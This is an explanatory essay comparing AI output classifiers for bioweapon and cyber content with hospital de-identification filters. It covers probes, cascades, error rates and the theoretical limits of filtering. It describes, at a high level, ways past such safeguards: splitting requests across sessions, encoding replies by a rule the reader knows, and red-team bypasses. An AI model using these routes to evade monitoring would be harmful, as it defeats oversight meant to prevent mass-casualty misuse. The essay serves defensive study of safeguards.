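Some lessons from medical de-identification carry over to filters for dangerous technical instructions, but most need changing. Developers should still report errors by category and plan for leaks. They should also test on their own users' text and judge a filter by what readers can do with what gets through, though both are harder when experts disagree about what to block. The lesson that an extra layer catches more but raises more false alarms doesn't always hold, because AI developers often add layers to reduce false alarms.

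### How a general output classifier works

A hospital filter marks words to remove. A general output classifier instead estimates whether a reply contains forbidden content, such as help with making a biological weapon. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic builds one:

1. Staff write a policy, called a constitution, that sets out forbidden and permitted content.
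2. They use the policy to generate synthetic conversations of both kinds.
3. They train a language model on these conversations to score how likely an exchange is to be harmful.
4. While the AI model writes a reply, the classifier scores it a few tokens at a time, together with the user's message.
5. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

In most of their tests, the researchers set the threshold so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models.

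They also built a much cheaper detector, called a linear probe. An AI model computes thousands of internal numbers for each token it processes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score, z, which it converts into a probability:

Probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For an open model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a small separate classifier.

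Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score unfinished replies. Two replies may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one turns to something forbidden. The researchers therefore give most weight in training to the points where the probe rates harm as most likely, so it isn't penalised for rating the shared opening as harmless.

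One odd token can produce a very high score, so the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens in training and use a similar running average afterwards. If 15 tokens score −2 and the last scores 6, the last token alone would give a 99.8% probability of harm, but the average score of −1.5 gives 18%.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight.

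OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its models, describes a similar arrangement. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model checks them against the policy and blocks high-risk replies. For some riskier uses, a detector monitoring the AI model's internal numbers can pause a reply while a second check runs.

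A developer can also skip training a classifier and give a written policy to a general reasoning model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose, but says a classifier trained for the task may do better on complex risks.

### What error rates have developers published?

Anthropic's main published figure is the share of real traffic that its classifiers refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues found that the first version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

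The 2026 version would have refused 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on live traffic. Out of a million queries, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second classifier, and the system would refuse about 500. Some of those 500 would be harmful, so the false-alarm rate must be lower than 0.05%.

The new design explains little of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. Different thresholds, newer models and different traffic probably account for most of the change. The new design more clearly reduced the computing power needed, to 3.5% of what the rebuilt one used.

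OpenAI instead reports recall on difficult test sets that it builds itself. The first two rows below come from the GPT-5 system card (2025), which also includes precision. The others come from the GPT-5.6 system card (2026), which includes recall but not precision.

| Filter | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, topic classifier for biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5, reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 64.7% |
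| GPT-5.6, whole monitoring system, biology | 94.8% | |
| GPT-5.6, whole monitoring system, cybersecurity | 80.6% | |

The reasoning monitor's scores are low partly because OpenAI tested it on borderline cases and on attacks that an earlier version had missed. OpenAI says it deliberately favoured recall over precision, so the system sometimes blocks safe uses. Without a precision figure for GPT-5.6, readers can't tell how many harmless replies the system blocked to reach its recall.

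An outside test measured both misses and false alarms. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent OpenAI's models harmless requests and requests that it thought they should refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 33.8% of the requests it should have refused, by SecureBio's judgment, and refused 1% of the harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra allowed about half as many, 17.1%, but refused 4.7% of the harmless ones. These refusals include the model's own as well as blocks by the filters.

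If only one request in a thousand were harmful, and the same rates applied, the change would block about 220 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one. That could be a good tradeoff when filtering requests for help with a biological weapon, but a terrible one for most other content.

### How the conditions differ from a hospital's

Safe Harbor gives hospitals a fixed list of 18 kinds of identifier, and clinicians in the Oxford study always agreed about a missed word once someone pointed it out. Experts agree less readily about dangerous biology. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5 card that its policy may conflict with some experts' judgements because the field has no full consensus. Useful medical research can involve dangerous material. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also gives the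 example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom.

Unlike nurses writing notes, some AI users deliberately try to evade output classifiers, so a classifier's recall on ordinary requests may poorly predict its recall against those users.

Hospitals and AI developers also handle sensitive content differently once they find it. A hospital can delete a name and still have a useful note. If a developer deleted a few words from dangerous instructions, the reader might be able to fill the gaps, and deleting every dangerous part might leave no answer at all. Developers therefore usually withhold the whole reply. When Fable 5's biology classifier triggers, Anthropic's system sends the request to Opus 5, a less capable model. A false alarm then does less harm to the user, who still gets an answer, so a cautious threshold is easier to justify.

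A hospital can also filter notes in a batch and check a sample before releasing any of them. A chat classifier has to act while the user waits, and may stop a reply only after the user has read the beginning, as happened with ChatGPT's blocked names. In an earlier safeguards report, Anthropic describes using more powerful classifiers offline to look for attempts to get around the safeguards. Offline checks like these can find a leak, but only after the user has read it.

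Finally, many people who read hospital notes have signed an agreement, but almost anyone can use a public chatbot. Developers now make some exceptions for vetted users. In one OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests for code that demonstrates a security flaw, compared with 92% under the settings for defenders in a program called Daybreak Blue. Whether this kind of output should be filtered depends on the reader as well as the text.

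### Reporting errors by category and by document

This lesson holds for other sensitive output, although the equivalent of a document may be a conversation or everything one user receives. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6's monitoring system missed 5.2% of the biology cases and 19.4% of the cybersecurity cases. A single average would hide that difference, just as an overall score can hide a hospital filter's failures on places or phone numbers.

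The false-alarm rate per conversation matters because false alarms accumulate. If a classifier had an independent 0.05% chance of wrongly refusing each query, about 1% of 20-query conversations would contain a false alarm. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards at launch were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of queries in the earlier trial, because a session may contain many queries and Fable 5's safeguards blocked a much wider range of topics.

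A leak can do less harm when someone needs several forbidden answers. One missed name may expose a patient, but OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need help with many steps. Suppose they need three forbidden answers and the filter catches 89.7% of such replies, which was its recall for biology replies in the GPT-5.6 test. If the misses are independent and the person gets one try at each answer, the chance of getting all three is 0.103³, or about 1 in 900.

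Those assumptions overstate how much protection the filter gives. People can try again, and a filter that misses one request will probably miss similar ones, as a hospital filter may repeatedly miss the same unusual surname. Developers should test how often someone can complete a whole task, as well as report the share of replies that a filter catches.

### Testing on local text, and testing again

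This lesson holds too, but a developer has no undisputed gold standard to test against. OpenAI measured 94.8% recall for GPT-5.6's monitoring system in biology, yet GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The two tests used different requests, and SecureBio may have wanted the model to refuse some that OpenAI's policy allows. When a developer changes its policy, the right answers change too, as Privacy Filter's developers found when they fine-tuned it to SPY's narrower definition of personal details.

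Results on public data don't transfer exactly either. Cunningham and colleagues set their rebuilt older system and a newer one to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the older system refused 0.073% and the newer one 0.038%. Both rates were below 0.1%, but the newer system's was much further below, so a developer could not have predicted either rate from the public test.

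A new AI model requires new tests even if the policy stays the same. Detectors that use a model's internal numbers depend on that model, so OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each one.

Repeated testing can lead to large improvements. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Staff later rewrote the policy to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous content, but its announcement doesn't include recall for either version.

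A filter can intervene less often because its policy has loosened, even if it has become no more accurate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards per coding session, but part of the reason is that Anthropic now lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities. To measure the change in accuracy, a developer would need to run the old and new classifiers on the same examples and score them against the same policy.

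### Adding layers

The lesson that extra layers raise recall but lower precision holds only when any layer can block a reply by itself. Hospitals often combine filters this way, removing whatever any detector marks. In a cascade, the first layer only selects cases for the second, so the second can reduce false alarms but can't catch anything the first missed. GPT-5's topic classifier missed 4% of the biology conversations in its test, and those conversations would never have reached the reasoning monitor.

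Averaging the scores of two classifiers can reduce both kinds of error. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted several classifiers to the same refusal rate on WildChat and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain forbidden information. The probe combined with a small separate classifier let through fewer harmful replies than either alone. The researchers chose the weights for the average using the test data, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

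The hospital advice to combine different kinds of detector also holds. Adding the probe to the small classifier helped more than adding another separate classifier, whose scores were more closely correlated with the small classifier's.

Checking both the prompt and the reply adds less than it might seem. If OpenAI's overall recall counts a case as caught when the system flags either one, the formula for independent misses gives these results for GPT-5.6:

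| Subject | Prompt check | Reply check | Both, by the formula | Overall, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 94.9% | 80.6% |

In cybersecurity, overall recall was less than one percentage point higher than with the reply check alone. The same monitoring system checks both prompts and replies, so it probably makes the same mistakes on both. Separately from the classifiers, OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, partly to avoid such shared errors.

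### Judging what a reader can work out

This lesson also holds for dangerous instructions. Krčo and colleagues tested whether an attacker could still single someone out after a filter had removed the listed details. The equivalent test for dangerous instructions is whether someone could complete a harmful task using everything the filter let through. The GPT-6 Astra card warns that a user could combine steps from several sessions or accounts, each permitted on its own.

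A developer can't run this test by searching for strings. Ahrend and colleagues could count exact copies of a phone number, but instructions can take many forms, and some are too vague to be useful. SecureBio notes that when GPT-5.6 Sol answered instead of refusing, its answers varied substantially in risk. Counting refusals, like counting deleted names, therefore doesn't measure the risk in what remains.

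Cunningham and colleagues came closer to measuring usefulness. For each forbidden question, they used language models to list the points a detailed answer would cover. They counted a reply as harmful if it covered at least half as many of these points as an unfiltered model's reply. This separates a vague answer from a useful one, but someone might still combine several replies that each fall below the limit.

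In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI judged the risk from combining harmless pieces of information to be low, citing a test in which novices gained no significant advantage from the model. The test measured the right outcome, but it can't show what an expert could do with the same pieces, or what a novice could do with a more capable model.

### Can a filter recognise every forbidden meaning?

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two main arguments that no filter can, in theory, catch all sensitive output. The first uses Rice's theorem from computer science. No procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs or none have it. So no filter could correctly judge every program that an AI model might write. The researchers accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have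 limited memory, but point out that detecting malicious software is very difficult in practice too.

The second argument applies even to short texts. A model can transform a text by a rule, and a reader who knows the rule can reverse it. If the filter has no information about which rules the reader knows, any harmless-looking reply could stand for a forbidden one, and the filter could exclude every such possibility only by blocking everything.

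This proof assumes that the model can follow any rule accurately. It also requires a filter to be certain, while real filters work with probabilities. A reply about pruning roses could have a hidden meaning, but it almost never does. A classifier that checks the user's message along with the reply also has more evidence than the proof allows.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to prove similar limits in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They assume that some puzzles are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. They prove that some models would respond harmfully to prompts that no filter much faster than the model could tell from innocent ones. They also prove that a model's harmful replies could be indistinguishable from safe ones to any efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model.

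Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, and note that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their result therefore matters little for a filter that looks for personal details, such as phone numbers. They give the harder example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client. To catch this, a filter might have to predict what would happen if someone carried out the plan.

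Neither paper shows how often a real filter fails, and even an imperfect filter can make misuse slower and harder. Testers of Anthropic's 2026 system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one method that drew detailed answers to most of eight forbidden questions. Testers of the older design had found 13 such methods in 695,000 attempts. That is almost four times the failure rate, but with so few failures, the difference could be due to chance.

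Other safeguards have done worse. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found general ways past GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours, though the testers knew more about the safeguards than an ordinary attacker would. On this evidence, filters can reduce the risk of misuse, but a developer shouldn't rely on them alone to prevent a catastrophe. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, which includes controlling access and monitoring users.

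### Planning for leaks

This lesson holds at least as strongly for other kinds of sensitive output as it does in medicine, although one hospital method, replacing real names with invented surrogates, fails. Surrogates can hide a name the filter missed, but accurate instructions that it missed are just as useful to someone who recognises them among invented ones. Access controls, monitoring and repairs still apply.

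For GPT-5, OpenAI planned to find suspicious accounts through automated checks and human review, ban their users and, in extreme cases, notify the police. It also ran a bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, and had a procedure for fixing those flaws quickly. These measures suit a threat that develops over weeks, since someone who gets one answer may lose access before getting the rest. They would do little to prevent serious harm if a single reply were enough to cause it.

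After a method of getting past Fable 5's safeguards prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier blocks other methods, just as adding a rule for six-part names to Philter wouldn't show how well it handles other unusual names.

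Developers also need to decide in advance which leaks are urgent. A stray initial in a hospital note matters less than a full name, and a vague answer about a pathogen matters less than a usable protocol. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic says the industry has no common standard for describing how serious a safeguard bypass is. Without one, a count of bypasses can't show whether one company's safeguards are better than another's.

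Monitoring can itself create a privacy problem, because a developer that looks for misuse across many sessions may have to keep users' conversations, including their personal details. For business customers, Anthropic has designed a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. By default, the customer's staff do any human review.
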